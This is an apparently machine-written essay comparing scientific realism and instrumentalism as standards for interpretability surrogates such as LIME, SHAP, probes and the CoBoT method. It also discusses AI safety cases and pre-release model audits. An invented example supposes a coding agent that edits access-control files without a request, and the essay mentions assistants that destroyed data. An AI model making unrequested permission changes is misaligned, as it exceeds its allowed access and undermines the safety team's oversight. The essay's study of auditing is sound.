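# Should interpretability surrogates be judged as true descriptions or useful instruments?

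## What a surrogate explanation is and where it is used

An interpretability surrogate is a simpler model or description that stands in for a neural network, called the target model, so that people can draw conclusions about the network by reading the surrogate. It may be a list of if-then rules, a few weighted inputs, a diagram of some of the network's parts or a paragraph of English. People use surrogates to understand single decisions, such as a refused loan, and AI developers have begun to use them when checking a model before release. People disagree about whether a good surrogate has to be true of what happens inside the target model or only has to lead people to correct conclusions. Philosophers of science have had much the same dispute about theories, with realists requiring truth and instrumentalists requiring only that a theory work as a tool.

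### Why nobody can read a network like a program

A programmer who wants to know why a conventional program refused a loan can open the source code and find the line responsible, which somebody wrote, usually for a reason. A neural network's source code is short and covers only the arithmetic, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. What the network does depends on the weights. A large model has billions of them, and nobody chose their values, which were set during training by nudging each weight in whatever direction reduced the errors on a mass of examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Fleisher (2022)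 likewise argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that such systems are opaque because they are very complex and "trained rather than programmed".

Engineers can print out every weight in a network and every activation, the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input, but the printout does not help much. Early researchers hoped that each neuron, the smallest unit of a network, would represent one thing, but single neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. So did attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. A network can also use an algorithm that no one would have thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It added using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, and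 researchers understood this only in retrospect.

People explain a complex model by substituting one they can understand. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a separate "explanation model" because nobody can follow it. They define an explanation model as any interpretable approximation of the original. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a more general definition, in which anyone who offers an explanation has chosen which questions about the target model the surrogate must answer, what form the surrogate may take, and how to score its errors. Some questions concern only outputs, such as what the model will do with a given input. Others concern interventions on its internals, such as what it would have done if somebody had forced a particular activation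 to zero.

A surrogate can therefore be right in two ways. Behavioural fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the target model on a stated set of inputs. Explanatory faithfulness is how well its steps correspond to the steps inside the target model. Neither guarantees the other. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies a related case, in which openly available language models stood in for closed ones, and reports that neither agreement in predictions nor agreement in mechanism ensured that the two models relied on the same parts of the input.

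### The main kinds of surrogate

Some surrogates cover the whole target model, such as a decision tree that imitates a network everywhere. Others cover a single output, such as a linear formula that imitates the network only near one input. *Fairwashing* (2019) calls the first task model explanation and the second outcome explanation.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method for explaining single outputs. LIME makes many variants of an input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the target model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original and using only a few of the words or patches. The surrogate g is chosen to minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between g and the target model f in the neighbourhood π, and Ω is a penalty for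 complexity. The paper's main example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not trained on. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, also gives each input a share of the credit, but it takes its rule from game theory. Suppose a credit model outputs a 20% risk of default with no facts about the applicant, 50% with only a past default, 30% with only the fact that the applicant rents, and 90% with both. The past default raises the risk by 30 points if it is added first and by 60 if it is added second, so its share, called its Shapley value, is the average, 45. Renting gets the average of 10 and 40, which is 25, and the two shares sum to the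 full 70-point increase. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this averaging rule meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, missing inputs get nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model changes in a way that keeps that input's contribution the same or increases it.

The proof does not define what it means for an input to be missing. Common versions of SHAP replace missing inputs with values from a background data set, which someone has to choose. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey this family of methods and conclude that none is free of such assumptions. These choices affect the explanations in practice. On the credit-risk predictions in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP agreed on eight of the ten most important factors but not on their order, and the factor that LIME ranked first came eleventh under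 SHAP. A good fit does not show that the shares are stable either. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), dividing numerical inputs into different ranges changed LIME's weights while its fit to the target model stayed essentially constant.

Rule lists and small decision trees can explain a whole model. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares them to toy models in science, such as the ideal gas. One of his examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest (a large set of trees that vote), which sorted patients by their risk of type 2 diabetes. The extracted tree was less accurate than the forest, but in a user study people answered more questions about risky groups of patients correctly with the tree than with a rule list. Not every rule list is a surrogate. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in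 *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish models that people can read directly from explanations added afterwards. Páez also counts as a toy surrogate a bail checklist that used only a defendant's age and past failures to appear, and matched random forests with 64 inputs. If a court used the checklist itself to make decisions, there would be no opaque model to explain.

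All of these methods can treat the target model as a sealed box. The remaining kinds open it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, for instance whether a film review is favourable. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Nor does it always show that the network learned to represent the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a sentiment probe that scored better than chance on a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The probe could do this because the activations still carried information about the words in the review.

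A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. A feature is a direction or pattern that researchers take to stand for a concept. Researchers don't pick the properties in advance. After the features are learned, a person or another model looks at the texts on which each feature is most active and proposes a name for it.

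A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that, according to the researcher, carries out one task. *Circuit Tracing* explicitly replaces some layers of a language model with a more readable component trained to approximate them, then traces the computation through this "replacement model" as a graph for a given prompt. Strictly, the graph describes the replacement model, and it describes the target model only to the extent that the two compute in the same way.

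Explanations in words are the newest kind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, both derived from the target model. One turns an activation into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. English replaces the sparse autoencoder's learned list (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. The method proved useful in the audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the idea that the user's first language was really Russian recurred in the descriptions. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English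 with untranslated replies.

The same descriptions also make false claims about the text that the target model is reading, at a rate that stayed roughly flat through training. A description can contain enough information to rebuild or identify an activation without describing it accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, while simple linear probes did better at classifying the same activations.

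### A model of a model

A network may represent the world, and a surrogate represents the network, but these two relations are easy to confuse. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to the word "feature", which can mean either something inside the network (what philosophers call the vehicle) or the thing outside it that the vehicle stands for (the content), such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A surrogate that pairs the two mentions the bridge, but its claim is about the network, namely that an internal pattern carries information about the bridge and that later steps use it.

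Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain in which the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates some phenomenon. Reliability checks compare the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness checks compare the explanation with the model. Their argument is aimed at scientists who explain an accurate model and then claim a discovery about nature. Even perfect results on both checks would not justify that inference, because a model can predict a phenomenon without working the way the phenomenon does.

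The LIME explanation of the newsgroup classifier showed that the classifier relied on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with atheism. That made the explanation informative about the classifier, though useless for learning about religion. Whether a surrogate must be true is a question about its relation to the network, and a surrogate can describe a network accurately even when the network is wrong about the world.

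### Helping a user and supporting a safety case

One use of surrogates is to help people understand a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The surrogate lists sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it, and the doctor decides whether to accept the prediction. Páez focuses on lay people affected by automated decisions, to whom European data protection law promises "meaningful information about the logic involved". He values a surrogate for what it enables them to do, such as change their circumstances to get a different decision, and he thinks the amount of detail required depends on their needs.

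The other purpose is to support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. A safety case has a top claim, for instance that the system will not cause a certain harm above a certain rate. An argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims and explains why they add up to it. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smaller claims. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine one of the claims, and the developers of a sound case look for defeaters before critics do.

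People tend to skip the middle layer, the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues fault one published template for AI systems because it places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. The same gap can occur when the evidence is an interpretability result. If the evidence is a circuit diagram, someone still has to argue from it to the rate of harm.

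### An invented example: the coding agent

A company uses a coding agent, an AI system that carries out written requests (tickets) from staff by changing production code, the code that runs the live service. The agent, the company and the figures are invented, but Vidal and Ferry cite coding assistants that caused catastrophic loss of data. The agent can edit access-control files, which determine who may see or change what. The company has a one-sentence surrogate for the agent: it edits access-control files only when staff request it in the ticket. Engineers might have derived this surrogate by extracting a rule from logs of past tasks, probing the agent's activations for a request to change permissions, or tracing a circuit that links such a request to the edit.

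A developer notices that the agent has given contractors access to the billing records. She recalls the surrogate, opens the ticket and finds a request for exactly this change. She now understands the edit and returns to her other work.

The company's safety team has a more demanding use for the same sentence. It supports the top claim of the team's safety case, that unrequested edits to access-control files occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. The team argues that the agent edits these files only after finding a request in the ticket, and that it seldom finds a request where there is none, so unrequested edits must be rare. The team's evidence comes from test runs and experiments on the agent's activations. One possible defeater is that the agent responds to something that usually accompanies the request rather than to the request itself, such as the name of the security team, which files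 nearly all the tickets about permissions. The agent might then edit the files when that team has only reported a spelling mistake.

If that defeater holds, the surrogate is false as an account of how the agent decides, though it may fit every edit the agent has made so far. The developer was still right about the billing records, but the safety team may be wrong, because its claim also covers tickets that nobody has written yet. Does the surrogate have to be true, or only useful, and is the answer the same for the developer and the safety team?

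## Realism and instrumentalism in the philosophy of science

Astronomers argued over whether a useful theory also has to be true long before anyone asked this about other sciences. Until the seventeenth century, astronomy was almost the only science whose theories gave numbers that people could check against precise observation. The French physicist Pierre Duhem traces the argument from Plato to Galileo in *To Save the Phenomena* (1969), an essay first published in French in 1908.

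### Saving the phenomena

Plato asked mathematicians which combinations of uniform circular motions would "save the appearances", meaning reproduce the planets' paths across the sky. An astronomer who found such a combination had completed the task. But Aristotle held that the earth stood still at the centre of hard, turning spheres, and he would have rejected any scheme that conflicted with this physics, however well it reproduced the planets' paths.

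The difference between Plato and Aristotle matters mainly because more than one scheme can match the sky. Hipparchus proved that two schemes fit the sun's motion equally well. The sun seems to move faster at some times of year than at others. An astronomer can account for this by putting the sun on a circle whose centre lies some distance from the earth (an eccentric), or on a small circle (an epicycle) whose centre travels round a large circle centred on the earth. If the epicycle turns at the right rate, the line from its centre to the sun always points in the same direction. In the eccentric scheme, the path from the earth to the sun is then a fixed step followed by a turning one, and in the epicycle scheme it is the same two steps in reverse order. Both schemes put the sun in the same place at every moment, so no observation of its position can favour either.

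Copernicus believed that the earth really moves, and he argued for this in *On the Revolutions of the Celestial Spheres* (1543). But Andreas Osiander added an unsigned preface, in which he told readers that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true, or even likely, as long as the calculations agree with observation. Kepler later identified Osiander as its author from a handwritten note in his own copy of the book. In 1615, Cardinal Bellarmine took a view similar to Osiander's. He was content for Galileo to hold that a moving earth accounts for the appearances better than the older system of circles did, but he strongly doubted that anyone could show that the earth really moves.

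Galileo thought he could prove Copernicus right by elimination, since Ptolemy's earth-centred system disagreed with observation and Copernicus's agreed with it. Duhem objected that refuting one system does not prove the other, because they are not the only possibilities. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, fit all the observations that people then cited for Copernicus. Galileo's argument would have worked only if somebody had shown that no other hypothesis could do as well, and nobody had. Duhem concluded that logic was on the side of Osiander and Bellarmine, though he granted that Kepler and Galileo did far more for experimental science than their cautious critics.

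Historians doubt the first part of this story. McMullin's *Comment* (1990) reports their objections that the Greek astronomers would hardly have insisted on circles and uniform speeds if they had wanted only a convenient formula, and that Ptolemy's views were more mixed than Duhem allowed. Duhem's point about logic does not depend on the Greeks, however. Galileo's argument that the earth moves was invalid, even though its conclusion is true.

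### Duhem's definition of a theory

Two years before the essay, in *La Théorie physique* (1906, in English *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*), Duhem had defined a physical theory as a system of mathematical propositions, deduced from a few principles, whose purpose is to represent a set of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. He denied that a theory is an explanation, which in his strict sense means stripping away the appearances to see the reality underneath. Acoustics can explain sound in this sense, because people can often see and touch the vibrations they hear. But the optics of his day described light as a vibration of the ether, a medium nobody could perceive, so physicists could show at most that everything happens as if the ether existed.

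Duhem's main worry about explanation was that it would make physics depend on metaphysics. To tell whether a theory had described the underlying reality, physicists would first need to know what that reality consists of, and philosophers have never agreed on this. A follower of Aristotle might accept the explanation that a magnet alters the "form" of a piece of iron, while a follower of Newton would say this only names what we don't understand and would ask for forces between particles.

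Duhem's definition avoids this dispute. A physicist chooses some measurable quantities, adopts hypotheses that relate them, derives the consequences and compares these with the experimental laws. The hypotheses may be arbitrary, provided they contain no contradiction. For Duhem, agreement with experiment is the only criterion of truth, and a "true" theory is one that represents the laws satisfactorily. The benefit is economy of thought. The law of refraction, sin *i* = *n* sin *r*, replaces countless separate observations with one relation between the angle at which light strikes a surface and the angle at which it continues on the other side. Optical theory condenses the many laws of light in the same way.

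This is instrumentalism, but Duhem qualified it. He thought that as a theory improves, physicists can't help suspecting that it is becoming a natural classification, whose groupings correspond to real relations among things. He compared them to a naturalist who sorts vertebrates by their organs and takes the resemblances as signs of actual kinship.

He illustrated the suspicion with a bet on whether a theory will correctly predict a phenomenon that nobody has yet examined. If the theory is only an ingenious way of organizing known laws, the bet would be foolish, because a new law would fit the theory only by luck. If its groupings reflect real relations, the bet is a good one. His example was Augustin Fresnel's theory of diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles, which Fresnel submitted for a French Academy of Sciences prize awarded in 1819. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, deduced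 from it that behind a small round screen there should be points on the axis as bright as if the screen were not there. This seemed absurd, but another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and found the light where Poisson had calculated it would be.

Duhem admitted that physicists cannot justify the belief in a natural classification by the methods of physics, but he thought they were equally unable to give it up. Scholars disagree about whether this makes him a realist. Lugg (1990), in *Pierre Duhem's conception of natural classification*, takes Duhem's remarks about convergence at face value. In reply, McMullin agrees that Duhem was no plain instrumentalist but denies that he was a realist about atoms or electrons. Dion stresses how far the theories physicists have now differ in status from the endpoint, a theory that is an image of the real order of things. McMullin's reading fits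 the text best, because Duhem believed in the relations that physical laws describe but objected on principle to inferring hidden entities to explain them.

### Constructive empiricism

The best-known modern alternative to realism comes from Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Van Fraassen defines scientific realism as the view that science aims to give "a literally true story of what the world is like", and that accepting a theory involves believing it is true. His own view, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. Informally, a theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable.

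Van Fraassen agrees with realists that people should read theories literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* gives two conditions for a literal reading. The theory's claims must be capable of being true or false, and an interpreter may not remove its implications about what exists. For example, an interpreter may not turn a theory that implies there are electrons into a summary of instrument readings. Unlike Duhem, who changed what it means for a theory to be true, van Fraassen keeps the ordinary meaning but requires something less than truth from a theory.

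His exact definition uses models, in the sense of mathematical structures that each represent one way the world could be if the theory held. Some parts of each model, its empirical substructures, represent observable things. Appearances are the structures that scientists can describe in reports of experiments and measurements. A theory T is empirically adequate if it has at least one model M such that every appearance A is isomorphic to (has exactly the same structure as) some empirical substructure E of M:

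∃M ∈ T such that, for every A, there is an E in M with A ≅ E.

A single model has to fit all the appearances, so physicists may not use one model for the planets and an incompatible one for falling stones.

Van Fraassen uses the example of Newton's mechanics. Newton thought that every body has a true velocity through absolute space, but people can observe only how bodies move relative to one another. If two bodies have true velocities *v* and *w*, an observer can measure only the difference *v* − *w*. Adding the same constant velocity *u* to everything in the universe leaves this difference unchanged, because (*v* + *u*) − (*w* + *u*) = *v* − *w*. A model in which the solar system is at rest and a model in which it drifts steadily through space therefore have the same observable content, so if one fits the appearances, the other does too. Someone can use Newton's theory without any opinion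 about which model is true.

Acceptance involves more than belief, though. A scientist who accepts a theory also commits to working within it and bets that it can account for new phenomena. Simplicity, convenience and explanatory power can be good reasons for making that commitment. Van Fraassen calls these virtues pragmatic, since they concern what people want from a theory and give no extra reason to think it true. On this account, a physicist can talk about electrons and answer questions about them with authority while remaining agnostic about whether they exist.

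Van Fraassen's doctrine concerns the aim of science, and he accepts that scientists can rationally believe in electrons even though that aim doesn't require it. He argues for believing only that a theory is empirically adequate because this is less risky than believing the theory is true. The weaker belief still goes far beyond the evidence, but accepting that risk does not oblige anyone to accept the larger risk of believing the theory is true.

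### How much an adequate theory has to fit

The risk is considerable, because van Fraassen's definition covers all actual observable phenomena, past, present and future, whether or not anyone observes them. A theory can therefore match every observation anyone will ever make and still not be empirically adequate. His example is a colony of bacteria in Antarctica during twelve hours several million years before there were people. The colony had a definite number of members at each moment. If no model of a theory of bacterial growth allows for those numbers along with all the other phenomena, the theory is not empirically adequate, although nobody will ever find out.

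Hricko (2025), in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, argues for a narrower requirement called manifest adequacy, under which a theory has to fit only the phenomena that people actually observe at some time, including in the future. He borrows the philosopher Hasok Chang's idea of an operational ideal, one that may be out of reach but that people can do something to approach. Scientists can approach manifest adequacy by making predictions, testing them and revising their theories. Hricko sees nothing that they could do to improve a theory's fit with phenomena that nobody ever observes, such as bacteria that nobody counted.

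Gideon Rosen had already raised an objection to manifest adequacy as the main aim of science. In his example, an archaeologist's theory of Etruscan urns fits every urn found so far, and only one unexcavated site might contain more. If the aim is to fit whatever people observe, the archaeologist should destroy the site, since that guarantees success. Hricko replies that science has several aims, none of them primary. If finding new phenomena is an aim in its own right, the archaeologist has a reason to dig.

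That reply gives the archaeologist a motive, but the standard itself is still odd. Suppose an earthquake permanently buries the site, and the urns in it would have contradicted the theory. The theory is then manifestly adequate only because of the earthquake. On van Fraassen's definition, it is inadequate whether or not the earthquake happens. His definition is also limited, because it covers only what actually happens. Some philosophers defend a stronger standard, modal empirical adequacy, which also requires a theory to fit phenomena that could have occurred but never do.

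### Where the observable ends

Constructive empiricism depends on a distinction between what people can and can't observe. As a rough guide, van Fraassen calls something observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it with our unaided senses if it were present to us. The moons of Jupiter count, because a traveller who went there could see them. Electrons don't count, and neither do bacteria visible only through a microscope. Counting the Antarctic colony as observable is therefore a little awkward for him, unless the count concerns what someone could read off without instruments. He says a microscope gives us an image, which he compares to a rainbow, which everyone can see although there is no coloured arch in the sky.

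Grover Maxwell argued in 1962 that any line between observation and theory is arbitrary. People look through empty space, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one, and nothing in that series marks the point where observation stops. Maxwell also imagined a mutant who could see ultraviolet light, and Paul Churchland later imagined humanoids whose left eyes work like electron microscopes, letting them see viruses directly.

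Van Fraassen answers that "observable" is vague but has clear cases at both ends, and that a vague distinction can still be useful. He accepts that the line would move if our senses changed or if creatures with different senses joined our community. Many critics think this gives human biology too much importance. *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), a draft chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, illustrates the objection with migratory birds, which can sense the earth's magnetic field. If people had that sense, van Fraassen would let them believe in the field because they sensed it. Since they don't, he counts the field as unobservable, although scientists with compasses may have mapped it more accurately than any bird could. Ian Hacking proposed instead that scientists have reason to believe in entities they can manipulate.

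The chapter traces van Fraassen's strictness to a deeper scepticism about induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about unexamined cases from examined ones. Van Fraassen wrote in 2007 that he does not think there is such a thing as induction in any form. But then it is hard to see why belief in a theory's empirical adequacy should be better justified than belief in electrons. Rosen points out that the observations made so far fit the hypothesis that a theory is right about all observable phenomena no better than the hypothesis that it is right only about those observed up to now. Van Fraassen can reply that scientists need not believe either hypothesis, since he regards any consistent and coherent set of beliefs as rational. This reply keeps his position consistent but offers little guidance to someone who wants to know which theories to rely on.

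### The no-miracles argument

Realists think that empiricists leave the success of science unexplained. Their main argument, which Hilary Putnam put in its best-known form in 1975, runs as follows:

1. Our best theories make accurate predictions, some of them about phenomena that nobody had looked for.
2. If those theories are at least roughly true, including what they imply about unobservable things, such success is to be expected. If they are badly wrong, it is close to a miracle.
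3. No other explanation of the success is as good.
4. When one explanation of the facts is clearly better than its rivals, people should believe it.
5. So people should believe that our best theories are at least roughly true.

The fourth premise is the rule of inference to the best explanation. Detectives and doctors seem to use it all the time.

Van Fraassen's most famous reply attacks the third premise by offering a different explanation. He argues that theories compete, and scientists discard those that fail to predict observable regularities. It is therefore no more surprising that the surviving theories predict well than that surviving mice run away from cats. Realists answer that selection explains only why the theories still in use have a good record, not why any particular theory predicts well. For example, it doesn't explain why Fresnel's theory was right about light behind a screen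 when nobody had tested it on that case. The realists seem right about what selection explains, but an empiricist may deny that every success needs an explanation of that kind.

Van Fraassen also rejects the fourth premise. When people hear scratching in the wall at night and their cheese keeps disappearing, most infer that there is a mouse. He suggests that they may be following a more modest rule than inference to the best explanation, namely to believe that the best explanation is empirically adequate. Because a mouse is observable, both rules lead to the same belief. The rules differ only over unobservable things, so ordinary cases like this one cannot show which rule people follow.

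Van Fraassen raised another objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). People can compare only the explanations that somebody has thought of, and the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. To infer that it is true, they need reason to think that the truth is among the candidates. Duhem had made the same complaint about Galileo, who acted as if Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems were the only options. But the objection also applies to van Fraassen's modest rule. The best available theory may be wrong about observable things that nobody has checked, so a scientist who believes it is empirically adequate also assumes that the candidates include an empirically adequate theory.

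Duhem's own reasoning is close to the no-miracles argument, since he thought that successful predictions could not be an accident. McMullin asks why Duhem used such reasoning to support belief in real relations but not in tiny entities. He suggests it was partly because Duhem distrusted imagination and had seen metaphysical fashions spoil many attempts to describe hidden mechanisms.

### Explanation as an answer to a question

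Van Fraassen considers another short argument for realism: science aims to find explanations, and nothing is an explanation unless it is true, so science aims to find true theories. He rejects the second premise by giving a different account of explanation.

Van Fraassen proposes that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that context settles what the question is. Suppose a bridge collapses on a Tuesday and someone asks why. The collapse is the topic of the question. The question also has a contrast class, the set of alternatives the person has in mind. If they wonder why the bridge fell on Tuesday and not on Monday, the answer may be that a heavy lorry crossed it. If they wonder why this bridge fell and not the identical one upstream, the answer may be that its bolts had rusted. Finally, a relevance relation determines what sort of fact counts as an answer. An engineer wants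 a physical cause, while a lawyer may want to know whose duty it was to inspect the bolts.

A good explanation has to cite facts. If it attributes a collapse to rusted bolts, the bolts must really have rusted. But the theory that links the rust to the collapse need not be true. People still explain the tides with Newton's theory of gravity, even though physicists have replaced it. The quality of an explanation depends partly on what the person asking wants to know, so van Fraassen treats explanatory power as a reason to use a theory, not as a sign that it is true.

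Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this account puts no limit on the relevance relation. If any relation will do, any fact can explain any other, and an astrologer can explain the collapse by the position of Mars. Van Fraassen can reply that the sciences of the day determine which relations are acceptable. A realist will ask what makes those relations the right ones, and will probably answer that they correspond to real causes.

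### The pessimistic induction

Fresnel's surprising prediction is awkward for realists because it succeeded even though his theory was wrong about what light is. He thought of light as a vibration of the ether, and physicists later abandoned the ether.

In 1981 Larry Laudan collected many cases of theories that were successful in their day but turned out to be false about unobservable things. People use these cases to argue for the pessimistic induction, which says that scientists then had much the same grounds for confidence as scientists have now, so today's successful theories are probably false too. Even someone who distrusts that last step can use the cases against the second premise of the no-miracles argument, because they show that a theory can succeed without being true in the respects that matter to realists.

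Van Fraassen has good reason not to use the pessimistic induction, although its conclusion might seem to suit him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he rejects induction and does not regard belief in current theories as irrational.

Most realists reply by dividing theories into parts. Stathis Psillos, for instance, argues that the parts of past theories that produced their successes have largely survived, and that scientists discarded parts that did not contribute. Realists can therefore believe in the parts of current theories that produce their successes. Duhem had drawn a similar distinction in 1906. He held that a theory usually has a representative part, which orders the experimental laws, and an explanatory part, which clings to it like a parasite. The theory's successor keeps most of the representative part.

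His example was Descartes, who gave both a law of refraction and an account of what light is. Descartes thought light was a pressure passing instantly through a subtle matter that fills all space. In 1634 he wrote that any detectable delay in the arrival of light would overturn his entire philosophy. The Danish astronomer Ole Rømer later used the eclipses of Jupiter's moons to show that light takes time to travel. This disproved Descartes's account of light, but the law of refraction is still in textbooks.

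This history supports the claim that something survives when theories change, but it supports Duhem's modest realism about relations better than realism about unobservable entities. Fresnel's case is similar, since much of his mathematics remained in use after physicists abandoned the ether. A realist who wants to defend more than relations has to show that some claims about unobservable things also contributed to the theories' success.

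It is also hard to tell in advance which parts those are. Descartes staked everything on the part of his optics that failed. Duhem expected physicists to abandon atoms as they had other imagined mechanisms, and his two volumes on energetics, published in 1911, do not mention them, according to Stanley Jaki's introduction to Duhem's essay. By then other sceptics were beginning to accept atoms. Ernst Mach, who had long resisted them, reportedly said that he now believed in them after watching the flashes that a speck of radium produced on a screen. Duhem rejected atoms until his death in 1916, but physicists kept them.

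## Surrogates that need only match behaviour

Someone who agrees with van Fraassen about electrons can take the same view of neural networks. They would judge a surrogate only by its behavioural fidelity, meaning whether it matches the target model's behaviour wherever people can observe it, and would have no opinion on whether the surrogate's steps resemble the network's. Müller, Toborek and colleagues proposed building surrogates on this principle in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI* (2025 preprint), and the same group developed the proposal in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026).

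### A scientific theory of a black box

Methods such as LIME produce a separate explanation for each question, these explanations can conflict, and nobody keeps them. Müller and colleagues want each network to have a surrogate, maintained as a single record from which people can derive explanations as needed. They take three obligations from constructive empiricism. The surrogate must agree with the target model on all available observations. When a new observation contradicts it, it must be revised by a documented procedure until it agrees again. Its makers must also record their assumptions, design choices and revisions well enough for an outsider to audit them. Other merits, such as short rules, count as pragmatic virtues.

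Their example is a network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age classes using seven measurements such as shell size and weight. The surrogate is a set of boxes. Each box is a rule that gives a range for up to three measurements and the network's answer for animals within those ranges. On a chart with one axis per measurement, the ranges mark out a box. An algorithm called CoBoT (Constructive Box Theoriser) draws the boxes one observation at a time:

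1. CoBoT records the network's answer for an animal and runs LIME to find the three measurements that counted most in favour of that answer.
2. If this set of measurements is new, CoBoT starts a chart for it and draws a box around this one animal, labelled with the network's answer.
3. If the chart exists and the animal falls in a box with the right label, nothing changes.
4. If the animal falls outside every box, CoBoT tries to stretch a box with the same label to include it. If every such stretch would overlap another box, the animal gets a box of its own.
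5. If the animal falls in a box with the wrong label, CoBoT dissolves that box and gives each animal in it a box of its own. It then merges boxes that share a label, closest first, and undoes any merger that overlaps another box.

Suppose a chart has one axis, shell length, and one box, "young", drawn around animals of 20, 30 and 40 millimetres. If the network then classifies a 35-millimetre animal as old, CoBoT replaces the box with three: young from 20 to 30, old at 35 and young at 40. If two animals have identical values on the chosen measurements but the network classifies them differently, no set of boxes on that chart can fit both. CoBoT then allows one more measurement per rule and rebuilds everything from its stored records.

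LIME is a surprising choice for step 1 of an empiricist method. Müller and colleagues include it because many different surrogates can match the same outputs. They argue that a decision tree fitted to the network's answers might reproduce them all and still give no reason to think it follows the network's reasoning. Restricting each box to the measurements LIME picks out reduces the number of candidates. The preprint calls this a pragmatic virtue, and the 2026 paper treats the LIME scores as extra observations that the surrogate has to fit, while denying that they reveal the network's "real reasoning". But LIME's scores come from another surrogate and depend on its settings, so they are much less secure observations than the network's answers.

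### Agreement with the record and agreement with new cases

In the 2026 proof of concept, CoBoT processed 4,177 observations, of which 187 (4.5%) required a revision. It ended with 20 boxes spread over 16 sets of measurements, and these agree with the network on every observation. The network chose the right age class only 64% of the time on validation data, but this doesn't count against the surrogate, which is supposed to reproduce the network's mistakes.

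The twenty boxes are a very compact summary that agrees perfectly with the records, but a list of all 4,177 records would agree perfectly too. Only the preference for short descriptions counts against the list. Müller and colleagues write that the surrogate "needs not give guarantees for unobserved black-box behaviour". This standard is much weaker than van Fraassen's empirical adequacy, which extends to cases nobody has recorded. The duty to revise brings it closer to Hricko's manifest adequacy, but at any moment it requires agreement only with the record so far.

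The preprint also required sufficient accuracy on cases that CoBoT had not processed. The 2026 paper drops this requirement and reports no such accuracy. The preprint's results show why the requirement matters. CoBoT guarantees agreement with every observation it accepts, whatever its settings. On a data set of seven kinds of dried bean, two versions of CoBoT agreed with the network on every case they were built from. On new cases, the version using LIME and two measurements per rule agreed with the network 97% of the time, while the version using a different attribution method and six measurements per rule agreed only 74% of the time.

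Even the higher figure overstates how well CoBoT can predict the network's answers. To place a new case, CoBoT needs to know which measurements mattered for the network's answer, so someone has to run the network first. Knowing which measurements mattered can also reveal the answer. When Müller and colleagues plotted their abalone observations, many sets of measurements seemed to go with only one age class. The surrogate is therefore better suited to explaining decisions the network has already made than to predicting new ones.

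It is also too easy for a surrogate to match a network's behaviour if its makers can discard the cases where the explanation method fails. On a breast cancer data set in the preprint, LIME found no measurement in favour of the network's answer in 56% of cases, so CoBoT could not use those cases. The 2026 version rejects observations whose scores are all negative. Scientists do discard faulty measurements, but here the network's answer was clear and the fault lay in the explanation method.

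### What counts as a phenomenon in a network

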